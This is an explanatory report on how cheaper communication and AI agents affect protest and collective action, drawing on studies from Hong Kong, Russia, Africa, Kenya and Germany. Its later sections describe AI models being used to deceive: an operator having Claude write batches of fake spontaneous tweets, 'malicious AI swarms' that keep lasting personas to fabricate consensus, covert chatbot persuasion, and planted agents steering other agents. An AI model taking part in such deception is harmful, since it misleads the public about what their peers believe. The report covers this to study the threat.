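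Surveys cannot easily show which of these reactions real protesters had. Opp and his colleagues surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in November and December 1990, and a large share said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. Lohmann objects that these people already knew the revolution had succeeded, and might have answered differently if it had failed. A better test would measure expectations before a protest, change them at random, and then see who went.

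*Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports such a test in Hong Kong, where opponents of Communist Party rule held a march every July 1. A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go, and what percentage of the other students in the study they thought planned to go. Students earned a bonus for accurate guesses. In fact, 17 percent planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure, and two weeks after the march they asked all the students whether they had gone. The 1,234 students who completed all three surveys fall into two groups, depending on whether their first guess was too low or too high.

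| First guess about others' plans | Told the true figure | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Too low (873 students) | 8 of 585 marched (1.4%) | 10 of 288 marched (3.5%) |
| Too high (361 students) | 18 of 248 marched (7.3%) | 1 of 113 marched (0.9%) |

Students who had guessed too low and were given the information raised their forecast of their fellow students' turnout by about 4.5 percentage points compared with similar students who weren't given it, and they were less likely to march. Those who had guessed too high lowered their forecast by about 9.5 points and were more likely to march. Overall, each additional percentage point of expected turnout reduced a student's own probability of marching by about half a point.

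The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, and the largest effect in the table rests on a comparison with a group of 113 students, only one of whom marched. If two more of them had gone, the effect would shrink from 6.4 percentage points to 4.6. The drop among students who had guessed too low is also only weakly significant. But the effect appears separately in two groups that the same information pushed in opposite directions. Participation is self-reported, but the students openly admitted to more sensitive things, such as support for Hong Kong's independence. Students who wanted to please the researchers would probably have said they followed the crowd, which would have produced the opposite result.

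Cantoni and colleagues offer three tentative explanations. First, once a march has enough people to send its message, further participants may add little. Consistent with this, more altruistic and cooperative students were more likely to march. Second, students believed that a larger march was more likely both to succeed and to provoke a violent crackdown, and some may have given more weight to the danger. Third, going to a small march shows more commitment than going to a large one. Students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had thought had friends with stronger antiauthoritarian views than other marchers' friends, and so had more reason to show their commitment.

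By contrast, a study by González, cited by Cantoni and colleagues, found that students in Chile were more likely to join protests when their peers did. The two findings are compatible because a student whose classmates protest learns more than how many are going. She also finds out where and when the protest is, and may learn something about the cause. The Hong Kong experiment changed only what students were told about turnout. That information was about fellow students in general, so the experiment did not test what happens when a close friend decides to go.

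Cantoni and colleagues expect high turnout to discourage others from joining mainly in long-running movements under governments that tolerate some protest. Each march in such a movement is one of many, so a person can skip one, and a small march is fairly safe while a very large one may not be. They expect high turnout to encourage others to join a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or end in defeat. Where a government punishes every protest, a crackdown will come whatever the turnout, and a larger crowd spreads the danger over more people. The effect could also reverse within one movement when turnout changes, as it does in Lohmann's model.

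An organizer who uses agents to tell every supporter that thousands have already signed up may therefore raise turnout in one setting and lower it in another. In a setting like Hong Kong's in 2016, an opponent could reduce turnout by exaggerating how many people plan to come. Sign-ups are also an unreliable guide to how many people will come. In the Hong Kong study, 17 percent of students said they would probably or certainly march, but only 3 percent did.

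## What cheaper communication did for protest before AI agents

Mobile phones and social networks made organizing easier long before AI agents did. Economists have measured the effect on protest most carefully in Russia in 2011 and across Africa between 1998 and 2012. In both places more people protested, but only where they already had grievances.

### Sharing in place of membership

In 2012 the political scientists W. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg described protests that had grown very large with hardly any organization able to offer Olson's selective incentives, a pattern they called connective action. In an older kind of campaign, a union or party asks people to join, accept its program and turn out when called. In connective action, people pick up a theme loose enough to fit their own lives, add a story or a photograph, and pass it on to friends, some of whom do the same. The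 friends respond, so the person who posts gets some recognition whether or not the campaign succeeds. That gives her a selfish reason to contribute, which Olson's farmer lacked. But the recognition is only for the post, and to join the march she still has to pay the fare, give up the afternoon and accept any risk of arrest.

Bennett and Segerberg sort mobilizations into three types by how much organizations control them. In the first, organizations run the campaign, settle the demands among themselves, and use social media mainly to reach and manage their supporters. Bennett and Segerberg regard this as ordinary collective action with better tools. In the second, organizations supply a website, some money and a broad theme, then stay in the background while people adapt the message for themselves. Put People First, a coalition of more than 160 unions, charities and religious groups, worked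 this way when it called a march in London before the 2009 G20 summit. Its website invited visitors to write their own message to the leaders, and about 35,000 people marched. In the third, people coordinate through their own networks and keep established organizations at a distance.

Spain's 15-M movement was of this last kind. It is named for May 15, 2011, when tens of thousands of people marched in dozens of cities a week before local elections. About a fifth of the workforce was unemployed. The marches were called by ¡Democracia Real YA! (Real Democracy Now), which was little more than a website linking small local groups. Most of the groups were only a few years old, and few offered membership. When police cleared an overnight camp from the Puerta del Sol in Madrid, larger crowds came back and camps appeared across the country.

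Occupy Wall Street followed in New York that September. A Canadian magazine, Adbusters, proposed the date, protesters camped in a park near Wall Street, and people in hundreds of other cities set up camps. Supporters could adopt the slogan "We are the 99 percent" without agreeing on a program. They posted photographs of themselves holding handwritten accounts of their debts and medical bills. Bennett and Segerberg's book *The Logic of Connective Action* describes how Occupy's protesters built media networks that moved resources and loosely connected the camps.

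These cases show how people organized, but not whether the networks brought out anyone who would otherwise have stayed at home. Spaniards had many reasons to march in 2011 and might have done so without the networks.

### Russia in 2011

*Facebook Causes Protests* (2019) gives two reasons why comparing places with many and few social media users cannot show whether social media causes protest. Such places also differ in income and other things that affect politics, and a protest may lead people to join a network rather than the reverse. Researchers therefore need a case where chance gave some places more users than others. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, found one in the early history of VKontakte (VK), Russia's most popular social network.

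Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He posted an invitation on a student forum and approved each of the first accounts himself, so the earliest users were mostly his fellow students. They came from all over Russia, and their friends and relatives at home joined early too. VK therefore spread earlier in cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in those years, and the difference was still visible in 2011.

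Enikolopov and colleagues counted the students from each of 625 cities who were born within two years of Durov. Some cities may always send more young people to a leading university, so they also counted students born three to seven years before him and three to seven years after. All but one city had fewer than 40 students in every group, and differences of a few students between groups are largely luck. Where Durov's group was 10 percent larger, VK had about 1.4 percent more users in 2011. The sizes of the older and younger groups made no such difference.

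The protests followed the parliamentary elections of December 4, 2011, in which fraud favored the ruling party, United Russia. In an earlier study, having a randomly assigned observer at a polling station cut the party's share of the vote there from 47 to 36 percent. In the first weekend after the elections, about 13 percent of the cities in the sample had a protest. Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that 10 percent more VK users, or about 1,400 more people in a typical city, raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent.

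These figures rested partly on an error. In their *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"* (2023), the three economists reported that they had used wrong coordinates for 58 cities, which distorted two of their control variables, the distances to Moscow and to Saint Petersburg. With the right coordinates, the two distances rise and fall almost exactly together. If the analysis includes both, the number of Durov's contemporaries no longer predicts VK use well enough to support any estimate. The F-statistic, the usual measure of that predictive strength, drops from about 11 to 0.7, and researchers generally want at least 10.

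Enikolopov and colleagues blame the overlap between the two distances, and they get estimates close to the original ones when they use only one of them. They prefer to replace straight-line distances with driving distances, which gives 4.3 percentage points and 18 percent. They chose this change after the original analysis had failed, so the new figures deserve some caution. Even without this change, with the correct coordinates and both distances included, cities that had sent more of Durov's contemporaries to the university had more protests in December 2011, while the older and younger groups show no clear link.

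The size of VK's effect is far less certain. The estimate is 4.3 points, but plausible values run from 1.6 to 11.6, and a plain comparison of cities that doesn't take the students into account gives only about half a point.

VK could have raised turnout by spreading bad news about the government, or by helping people who were already angry to find one another. The evidence favors the idea that it helped people find one another. In cities with more VK users, support for the ruling party was, if anything, higher, and political posts on VK were on average neutral or favorable to the government. VK had a stronger effect on turnout in large cities, where it is harder to bring strangers together. Protests in those cities were also smaller when users were divided between VK and Facebook, although people discussed the fraud on both. News can reach people on either network, but a plan to meet works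 best when everyone is on the same one. In 87 of the 133 cities that had protests, activists had created VK groups or events to organize them.

VK use had no visible effect on protest in a city until it passed a certain level. The same pattern would appear if a protest needed a minimum number of participants, or if crowds behaved as they do in Granovetter's model. The finding is also compatible with the Hong Kong experiment, since people need to know where and when to meet, however they react to the expected size of the crowd.

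*Social media and protest participation* (2023), the researchers' own summary, warns that the result may not hold elsewhere, because the protests were unexpected and the government had no time to prepare. Russia made no serious attempt to control online content until 2012. When the security service asked Durov to block opposition groups, he refused, and by 2014 he had lost control of the company.

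The study also cannot show how much AI agents would add. It compares cities where more or fewer people belonged to the same network, and an agent that drafts leaflets for one organizer does not put her neighbors in touch with each other. Agents that introduce people to one another, like those in the California village, come closer to what VK did. But they would work among people who already use online social networks, unlike most Russian internet users in 2006.

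### Mobile phones in Africa

In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) studied whether mobile phones helped people mobilize. They compared maps of phone coverage across Africa from 1998 to 2012 with records of where protests happened and survey answers about who had taken part.

Phone companies build first where they expect customers, so places with a signal differ from places without one. To get around this, Manacorda and Tesei used differences in how often lightning strikes each area. Lightning damages phone masts and power supplies, and coverage spread more slowly where it strikes often. The method assumes that lightning did not affect the trend in protests in any other way. In an earlier version of *Liberation Technology*, the estimated effects were, if anything, larger with this method than without it.

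Phones increased protest only during economic downturns. Manacorda and Tesei give two reasons. People have more to complain about in a downturn, and those with less work give up less by spending a day in the street. Phones made people respond more strongly both to the state of the economy and to whether their neighbors were protesting. The stronger response to the economy suggests that phones spread information, and the stronger response to neighbors suggests that they helped people coordinate.

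For many Africans in those years, a mobile phone was the first quick way to reach anyone beyond walking distance. Most people who could use an AI agent to organize a protest already have a phone and several messaging apps, so the African estimates are a poor guide to how much agents would add. They are a better guide to when agents might matter. If phones had no effect on protest in ordinary years, there is little reason to expect a smaller improvement in communication to have one in such years.

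### Germany, October 31, 2026

In the fall of 2026, a new, loosely organized group named "Gen Z regelt" (roughly, "Gen Z will sort it out") called for protests across Germany on October 31. Youth protests in France and Italy had inspired the group. It wanted more money for schools and psychotherapy, a lower cost of living and more climate protection, and it opposed compulsory military service and spending cuts at young people's expense.

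Gen Z steht auf's call to protest on 31 October spread through Instagram, TikTok, Telegram and a website. One version of the site, *Protest am 31. Oktober in 21 Städten*, lists 21 cities, in five of which the group organized the protest itself. Visitors could tap a city to promise to come, and the site showed everyone a running total that counted each device once. According to CrimethInc.'s *Gen Z Regulates* (2026), an account by two anarchists who took part, people could also use the site to report demonstrations elsewhere anonymously. By 31 October, protests were planned in more than 30 cities. In Bennett and Segerberg's terms, this was close to a crowd-enabled movement, since a small core supplied the theme, the date and the counter while strangers organized most of the marches.

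The counter showed each visitor how many others intended to come, which is what a person with a high threshold needs to know, but it forecast turnout poorly. Organizers initially expected 182,000 protesters, according to *Rioters loot stores in Frankfurt* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Afterwards they claimed about 120,000, according to *German rioters loot shops as 'Gen Z' demonstrations turn ugly* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. Police in Frankfurt, Munich and Berlin reported at most 18,000 protesters, half the roughly 36,000 on the organizers' website. Volksverpetzer, a German blog that campaigns against disinformation, added up the official figures in *The truth about the Gen Z protests* (2026) and got a total of at least around 50,000. So between a quarter and two-thirds of the expected number turned up, depending on whose count is right. Organizers and police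 often disagree about crowd sizes, and neither count here was independent.

The daytime marches were mostly peaceful, and some people came in Halloween costumes. Violence broke out in the evening. In Frankfurt, rioters threw Molotov cocktails and looted shops, including a gun store. Police used water cannon there and in Hamburg and Cologne. Several officers were injured according to the first reports, and more than 100 according to a later report by the news agency dpa that Volksverpetzer links to. Volksverpetzer found riots in five of the more than 30 cities.

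People disagreed about what this violence had to do with the movement. Before the protests, politicians from the governing Christian Democrats had warned that extremists would hijack them, and the federal interior ministry said that parts of the far left were helping to mobilize. Roman Poseck, the interior minister of the state of Hesse, blamed the Frankfurt riot on about 100 left-wing extremists who he said had infiltrated the protest. Volksverpetzer called the warnings baseless and argued that politicians and the media had drawn attention away from the movement's demands by talking about riots. To illustrate this, it deliberately used a misleading title picture, taken at riots in Düsseldorf after a World Cup match in July.

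The looting makes "baseless" hard to defend. But police described the main protests as very peaceful and said the riots often had nothing to do with them. "Gen Z regelt" had rejected violence on its website, but it had no members to discipline and no way to keep anyone out, since anybody could answer the call or hold a march under its name.

The same openness made it hard to tell who was behind the campaign. Reuters reported doubts about whether young people led it, given the mix of political and civil society groups involved. Germany's national organization of school students distanced itself from the campaign and planned its own day of protest for November 20.

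AI has no documented part in the organizing. The AFP and Reuters reports don't mention any, and the CrimethInc. account mentions AI only as a threat to young people's jobs. The Irish Times' *Europe confronts a new threat* (2026) lists "artificial intelligence" among its keywords, but its summary describes anonymous social media accounts that mobilize young people across borders, which people have run for years without AI. Someone may well have used a chatbot to draft a post or build a web page, as protesters in Kenya did in 2024 to explain a tax bill. Still, everything reporters and participants describe was possible with the tools of the 2010s.

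### What is left for AI agents to make cheaper

If a new group with no members can fill streets in more than 30 cities using a website and a few social media accounts, reaching people was already easy. Agents would save organizers the most work after the appeal goes out. German law, for example, requires organizers to register a demonstration 48 hours before they announce it, and CrimethInc. reports that many of the October marches were unregistered. An agent could prepare the forms for every city in an evening. It could also remind people who had promised to come and find them someone to travel with.

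Whether this raises turnout depends on conditions that agents do not create. Russians protested after a stolen election, when enough of them were on the same network, and Africans used phones to protest when their economies were failing. In a contented town, easier coordination would mostly produce unanswered invitations. In a city where prices have just jumped or an election was just stolen, it could bring people out sooner and in more places at once, before officials have decided how to respond.

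A researcher who compares protest in places with many and few AI agents during an ordinary year might find no difference and conclude that agents are harmless or useless. Manacorda and Tesei could have missed the effect of phones in the same way if they had looked only at years of economic growth.

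## What AI agents can do for organizers and participants

In June 2024, Kenya had a grievance that millions shared and a young population already online, the conditions under which phones and social networks had raised turnout elsewhere. Its protests are also among the most fully documented cases of a movement using generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. The protesters used chatbots, not agents, for research and messages, the early steps of organizing, and did nearly everything else themselves.

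### Kenya, June 2024

Kenya's Finance Bill 2024 proposed tax rises worth 346 billion shillings (about $2.7 billion), some of them on everyday goods such as bread. Few people could follow its language, so on June 13 a software engineer, Kelvin Ndemo, released Finance Bill GPT to explain it. It was a custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT that somebody has given instructions and documents. Ndemo gave it the bill and some news articles, according to Citizen Digital's *How custom ChatGPT tools became the new face of Kenyan civic education*, which calls him Kelvin Onkundi. Users could ask how a clause would affect the price of fuel, and the chatbot also gave out MPs' phone numbers. Other developers followed with Corrupt Politicians GPT, which listed the corruption allegations against a named official, with sources.

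People did the rest of the work. *Redefining AI for Africa* (Nyakundi and Orembo, 2024) traces the start of the movement to activists who shared the phone numbers of members of parliament. Some members complained that calls and texts drained their batteries in under 15 minutes. Volunteers explained the bill on TikTok in local languages and in sign language. Doctors ran free medical camps, lawyers represented people the police had arrested, and protesters warned one another about police movements on Zello, an app that turns phones into walkie-talkies. Semafor's *Kenyan protesters are using AI in their anti-government fight* (2024) reports that more than 34,000 people gave 29.8 million shillings (about $232,000) to a single online fundraiser for medical bills and funerals.

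Protests took place in 44 of Kenya's 47 counties, according to Amnesty International's *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests* (2025). On June 25 protesters entered the parliament building, and the next day President William Ruto announced that he would not sign the bill. By early July at least 39 people had died.

*When AI helped Gen Z take down the government*, in the Kenyan newspaper Nation, credits Ndemo's chatbot with starting the protests. It says the chatbot answered more than 50,000 questions, but gives no source. That would be about one question for every thousand Kenyans, although each person who asked could share the answer with many others. Sharing posts seems to have mattered more than writing them. Global Voices' *How Kenyans are using AI during protests* (2025) cites an analysis of 25 million protest posts on X in which only 2.8 percent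 were original and almost 90 percent were retweets. AI makes original posts easier to write, but a few good ones were enough once many people chose to repeat them.

*The Dawn of Generative AI-Enabled Political Activism*, published in Social Science Computer Review in January 2026, examines how young Kenyans used ChatGPT and the protest GPTs to mobilize. For *Digital Ruptures* (2025), Mwaura followed public discussions online and read reports by civil society groups. He found that activists used AI to simplify policy documents and to make satirical images, including pictures of the president in a coffin. Such research can show what people made and shared, but not how many marchers would have stayed home without the chatbots, because Kenya had no similar movement without them to compare.

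### Planning and paperwork

Movements elsewhere were slow to adopt AI. Erica Chenoweth, a Harvard political scientist who studies nonviolent resistance, discussed the reasons in *The AI and Democracy Movements Workshop* after a December 2024 workshop at the university's Ash Center. Chenoweth observes that activists mostly talked about AI as a means of surveillance and often didn't know what it could do for them. Training has since begun to close that gap.

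*Using AI Now to Improve Movements' Effectiveness*, a beginner's guide by the Venezuelan opposition politician Freddy Guevara, recommends chatbots for finding past campaigns to learn from, turning long documents into training material, and producing videos and translations on a small budget. Its most useful advice is to ask the model why a strategy could fail before carrying it out. Organizers still choose the strategy. Guevara says AI helped with the guide and supplied most of its closing line about real power lying with the people.

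The Human Rights Foundation, which supports dissidents, set up an "Agent Camp" to teach activists to use AI agents after OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, became popular in January 2026. In *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026), the foundation's Alex Gladstein argues that governments already have public relations firms, designers and investigators, while dissidents usually have none. He says agents can do for $10 or $100 what used to cost $10,000 or $100,000.

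In his essay he is advocating for his own project, and he names no campaign that agents helped to win. In his most developed example, which is hypothetical, a Turkish democracy group with 20 employees feeds its meeting transcripts and weekly updates to an AI, which can then draft a donor report in minutes. That would free staff for other work, but it would also put information about the whole organization in one place, where a hostile government could find it. The foundation therefore lets activists choose between leading commercial models, whose makers can read what activists type, and models that run in a sealed part of a cloud computer, where the computer's operator cannot see it.

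### Whether a conversation with AI gets people to act

The experimental evidence is on recruitment. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials in which 14,779 British adults each exchanged messages with an AI model for about seven minutes. The model tried to persuade most of them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or child poverty, and talked with the rest about something neutral, such as recycling. Signing required opening a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates from the sponsoring organization. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first trial and 19.7 in the second.

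Across the two trials, the researchers found no correlation between an approach's effect on people's opinions and its effect on whether they signed, though with only 15 conditions in one trial and eight in the other, they could have missed a moderate link. In the second trial, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to shift their opinions, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight approaches. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the techniques raised it by 23.7.

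Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. This fits the example of the tenant who would go to the hearing at a cost of $8 but not at $20. She already agrees, and a short conversation gets her past the effort of starting.

Conversations with AI had a similar immediate effect on donations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

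About four and a half months later, the same researchers offered participants another chance to donate and detected no effect from either. Changes in opinion were a little more durable. In their related experiments on policy questions, the AI initially moved people's opinions by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 1.9 points remained after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero.

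None of these trials measured votes or attendance at a protest. Signing a petition takes a minute and giving away a £1 bonus costs at most £1, while a march can take a day and end in arrest. The participants were also paid to sit through the conversation, and few people will volunteer for one. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion that people don't have to volunteer for. For eight weeks, 3,160 American voters used a chatbot for their own purposes, and for some of them it argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. For 40 percent of that group the subject never came up, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy to the home page. The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero,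 while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36.

Velez and colleagues conclude that laboratory experiments overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracy. An organizer can read this result differently, because her supporters have already agreed to hear from her and she has no reason to hide what she wants. But she still has to get them talking. If she writes to 10,000 people and one in fifty replies, she has 200 conversations, which would yield about 40 extra signatures at the better of the two petition results. Views alone may yield no signatures. In *It's time for movements to rethink social media* (Khalili, 2026), the campaigner Mehran Khalili describes making a petition video that at least a million people watched. The petition had 49,000 signatures two months earlier, and the total barely moved that week.

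### Agreeing on what to ask for

Once people have joined, they have to agree on demands. A 2024 DeepMind study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested the best-known way to use AI for this. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion. A language model drafts several statements meant to speak for the whole group, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks a winner by treating the predicted rankings as votes. Members then criticize the winning draft, and the model revises it. One system can consult many groups at once, whereas a human mediator would have to meet them in turn.

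Members can agree on a statement without settling the conflict between them. Suppose long-standing tenants pay low rents and want a cap on increases, while recent arrivals pay high rents and want a cut. Both groups might endorse a statement that rents should be fair, but the landlord could then split the movement by offering only the cap. The members have to decide which demand they would drop, and they are more likely to stand by that decision if they make it themselves.

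Guevara suggests a simpler use of AI that is already possible, in which a movement asks supporters several questions and a model sorts and ranks thousands of replies. This used to take money and months. The result depends on who replied and on whether the leaders publish findings that differ from what they wanted.

### Pledges that bind only if enough people sign

A conditional pledge deals with the fear of being the only one to act. Each person promises to take part if a stated number of others make the same promise, and if too few sign, nobody has to act. Crowdfunding sites work this way, and economists call the arrangement an assurance contract.

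Suppose the 1,000 tenants consider withholding a month's rent. The landlord will give in if at least 400 do it, and will punish the strikers if fewer do, at a loss of $200 to each. A successful strike costs each striker $20 worth of time and worry, but one tenant would value having stood with her neighbours at $50, so she would come out $30 ahead. (She gets the lower rent whether or not she strikes.) If p is the probability that the strike reaches 400, joining is worth

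30p − 200(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above 87 percent, and few tenants could be that sure of their neighbours. If the pledge takes effect only at 400 signatures, she no longer risks the $200 loss. Joining is then worth 30p, so she gains by signing if there is any chance of success.

The pledge does much less about free riding. A tenant who cares only about money, and would save $300 a year, gains $280 by signing if exactly 399 others sign, but spends $20 for nothing if 400 or more do. So she should sign only if exactly 399 other signatures are at least a fourteenth as likely as 400 or more. This tends to be true when she expects the pledge to fall a little short, but not when she expects it to succeed without her. Requiring all 1,000 signatures would make every one of them decisive, but then a single refusal would prevent the strike.

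In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the organizer pay everyone who signed if the pledge fails. At $5 each, she would owe at most $1,995. A tenant who expected failure would have a reason to sign, which makes failure less likely. The payment would also attract people who don't intend to strike.

AI agents could run such pledges cheaply and let each person set her own condition. If the 100 people in the threshold model's stalled crowd had each privately told an agent how many others they needed to see, the agent could work out that everyone's condition would be met if everyone came, and nobody would have to go first. The calculation is simple, but a trial would have to show that people state their conditions honestly and then turn up. Most of the Hong Kong students who had said they would march stayed away. False signatures are more dangerous here than in a petition. If the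 landlord planted 100 of the 400 names, the 300 real strikers would together lose $60,000.

### Scheduling and follow-up

So far, agents have scheduled group events on the scale of the San Francisco story event and the park cleanups, which people still had to host and attend. One reason to expect more from reminders is that asking people to plan when and where they would act was among the most effective techniques in the petition trials. In the week before a march, an agent can ask every supporter when and where they plan to join, and arrange a lift for anyone who needs one.

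Follow-up matters because the effects of one conversation fade. An agent can keep in touch for months at almost no cost, but nobody has yet tested whether people keep replying. In Kenya, the movement's next large effort was Tuko Kadi, a voter registration drive for the 2027 elections that began in March 2026. The Nordic Africa Institute's *#TukoKadi from streets to ballot box* (2026) describes it as relying on digital platforms, social networks and popular culture to overcome young people's reluctance to vote.

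### When participants have agents too

Participants may also come to rely on agents, as residents of the California village did for introductions. A person might ask her agent whether Saturday's march is worth attending, or let it speak for her in a discussion of the movement's demands. If thousands of people use agents built on the same few models, their decisions may no longer be independent.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, simulated a daily commute. Each day, fifty agents built on one GPT model chose between two identical roads, which slowed as more agents chose them. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the agents divided fairly evenly and the average trip took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the same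 message and switch to that road. About 96 percent of the agents crowded onto the road the message hadn't named, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. Any one of them could have cut its trip to about 26 minutes by changing roads alone, but the crowding lasted through all 100 rounds.

Twelve groups of people who played the same game stayed close to an even split. Agents built on Claude and Gemini leaned the same way as the GPT agents but did not get stuck, so the strength of the effect depends on the model. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people took the road the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

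Applying this to protests is an inference. Commuters want to avoid crowds while most protesters want to join them, and people can overrule their agents. But the threshold model gives reason to expect trouble, because in that model a crowd grows only if people differ in how many others must join before they do. Agents that react alike would remove some of those differences, so a march could fill at once or not at all. A single sentence in a news report, possibly planted by an opponent, might determine which happens.

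Agents that talk to one another can also change their minds together. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) let populations of agents settle on a shared word, then added committed agents that always used a different one. In a similar experiment with people, the group switched once a quarter of its members were committed. Among agents, the share needed depended on the model and the two words. In one case 3 percent was enough, while the reverse switch took more than 63 percent. When a word was hard to reach directly, an attacker could sometimes get there by first moving the population to a third word, although fewer than a tenth of such detours reduced the total number of committed agents needed.

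If members' agents ever negotiate a movement's slogan or the date of its march, a small number of planted agents might be able to steer the result. This is also an inference, and it goes further beyond the evidence. The models tested were small, agents lose nothing by changing a word, and members could ignore an outcome they disliked.

### Trust and courage

Many organizers think AI agents help with the wrong thing. Khalili argues that activists have come to mistake posting for organizing, when social media can only help them find people and the organizing has to happen elsewhere. Chenoweth says that "people power is about people" and recalls that activists once hoped for too much from the internet. In this view, movements lack trust and courage, and they have always been able to produce leaflets and schedule meetings.

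Evidence from Kenya supports much of this objection. A chatbot could explain a tax on bread, but the people who entered parliament faced armed police and relied on doctors, lawyers and donors willing to help strangers. The trials also support it, since they found the largest effects on easy actions by people who already agreed. The objection is weaker for a tenants' association, where nobody risks arrest and the usual obstacle is lack of time.

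Software can also make it a little safer or easier to take part. In June 2025, after a blogger died in police custody, a Kenyan developer built an online panic button that sends a protester's location to trusted contacts, though it helps only protesters who have such contacts. Another developer, Rose Njeri, built a website that let people send objections to that year's finance bill to the parliamentary committee in a few clicks. Police arrested her and prosecutors charged her under the cybercrime law, but a court ruled that the charges did not describe an offence.

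## Fake grassroots campaigns run by AI agents on social media

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people the company has banned from using its model Claude. One operator in Kenya used Claude to fake public opinion, ordering tweets in batches of exactly 50 and telling the model to make them look like spontaneous comments. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was breaking up ahead of the 2027 election. The operator used the same routine to advertise shops. Anthropic found no sign that the tweets had any effect beyond the fake accounts and local influencers who posted them.

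The real movement of 2024 needed few authors because its supporters mostly repeated one another's posts. The operator of the fake campaign could create as many authors as he or she wanted, but had nobody to repeat their posts. AI agents could change that if they can run accounts that real people come to know and believe.

### What agents add to trolls and bots

Before generative AI, fake grassroots campaigns could use simple bots or paid staff. Bots were cheap, but they repeated themselves and could not hold a conversation. Paid staff could, but they cost money and had little reason to do the job well. South Korea's intelligence service had this problem in 2012, when its officers posed as ordinary citizens on Twitter during the presidential election. The political scientist Franziska Keller and three colleagues studied the campaign in a 2020 article, *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, using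 a list of accounts that came out in court. Individual accounts did not stand out much, but as a group they left traces of coordination, such as posting the same text. Keller and colleagues explain this as a principal-agent problem, in which an employer cannot watch everything its staff do, and the staff do the minimum.

A language model can write each post from scratch at almost no cost, so the operator no longer depends on bored staff to write them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in January 2026, defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. Its 22 authors include the philosopher Nick Bostrom,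 the journalist Maria Ressa and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang.

The ability of AI agents to keep the same identity over time may matter most for collective action. People join a risky protest after several people they know have joined. They don't know a bot that pastes the same slogan under a thousand posts, but if ten accounts have spent six months in their neighborhood group, complaining about parking and asking after someone's dog, they may see them as ten acquaintances.

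By adapting its messages, a campaign run by AI agents could learn faster than a human team. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to test many slightly different messages, see which ones people respond to, and spread the most successful ones. Agents can also stay active around the clock for years, whereas most human-run campaigns end when the money runs out or the election is over.

### The argument about fabricated consensus

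Schroeder and colleagues argue that the main danger is a false impression of agreement. A swarm of AI agents posts the same idea in many separate communities, in each one's own idiom, and adds likes, so members see what looks like wide, independent support. People adjust their opinions more to what they think their peers believe than to evidence, so some adopt the idea and repeat it themselves, which makes part of the support real.

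Fake grassroots campaigns exploit people's habit of following majority opinion, which usually serves them well. Suppose a tenant cannot tell whether her landlord's repair plan is honest, and each neighbor who looks into it has a 60 percent chance of judging correctly. If 15 neighbors judge independently, the majority will be right 79 percent of the time, so she does well to follow it. If one operator wrote all 15 comments, they reflect only what the operator wants her to think. She cannot tell the two cases apart, so the more weight she gives the comments, as would be sensible if they were independent, the more the operator can mislead her.

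Experiments support the idea that apparent agreement can change people's opinions, at least over a short period. In a study published in Science in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen new comments on a news-sharing site a single fake upvote. Those comments ended up with scores 25 percent higher on average than untouched ones, because later readers followed the first vote. Fake downvotes did not have a similar effect, because readers corrected them. Thomas Zerback, Florian Töpfl and Maria Knöpfle later showed 2,353 people the kind of comments that pro-Russian astroturfers post under news stories. The comments shifted readers' opinions and made them less certain, in many cases even after a warning.

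Both experiments showed readers the fake material directly, whereas a real campaign has to reach people and then persuade them to act. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on conditions and are more likely on platforms that reward engagement and do little to check who is posting. They also note that people may retreat to smaller groups and trusted news outlets, which would weaken the effect.

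The paper rejects the idea that well-meaning swarms could cancel out malicious ones. Outrage and fear spread better than moderation, and honest campaigners cannot use deception or impersonation without ceasing to be honest. Unlike a swarm, an honest movement has supporters who can turn up in person, but this advantage matters less for influencing opinion, which is the paper's main subject.

### Simulated campaigns

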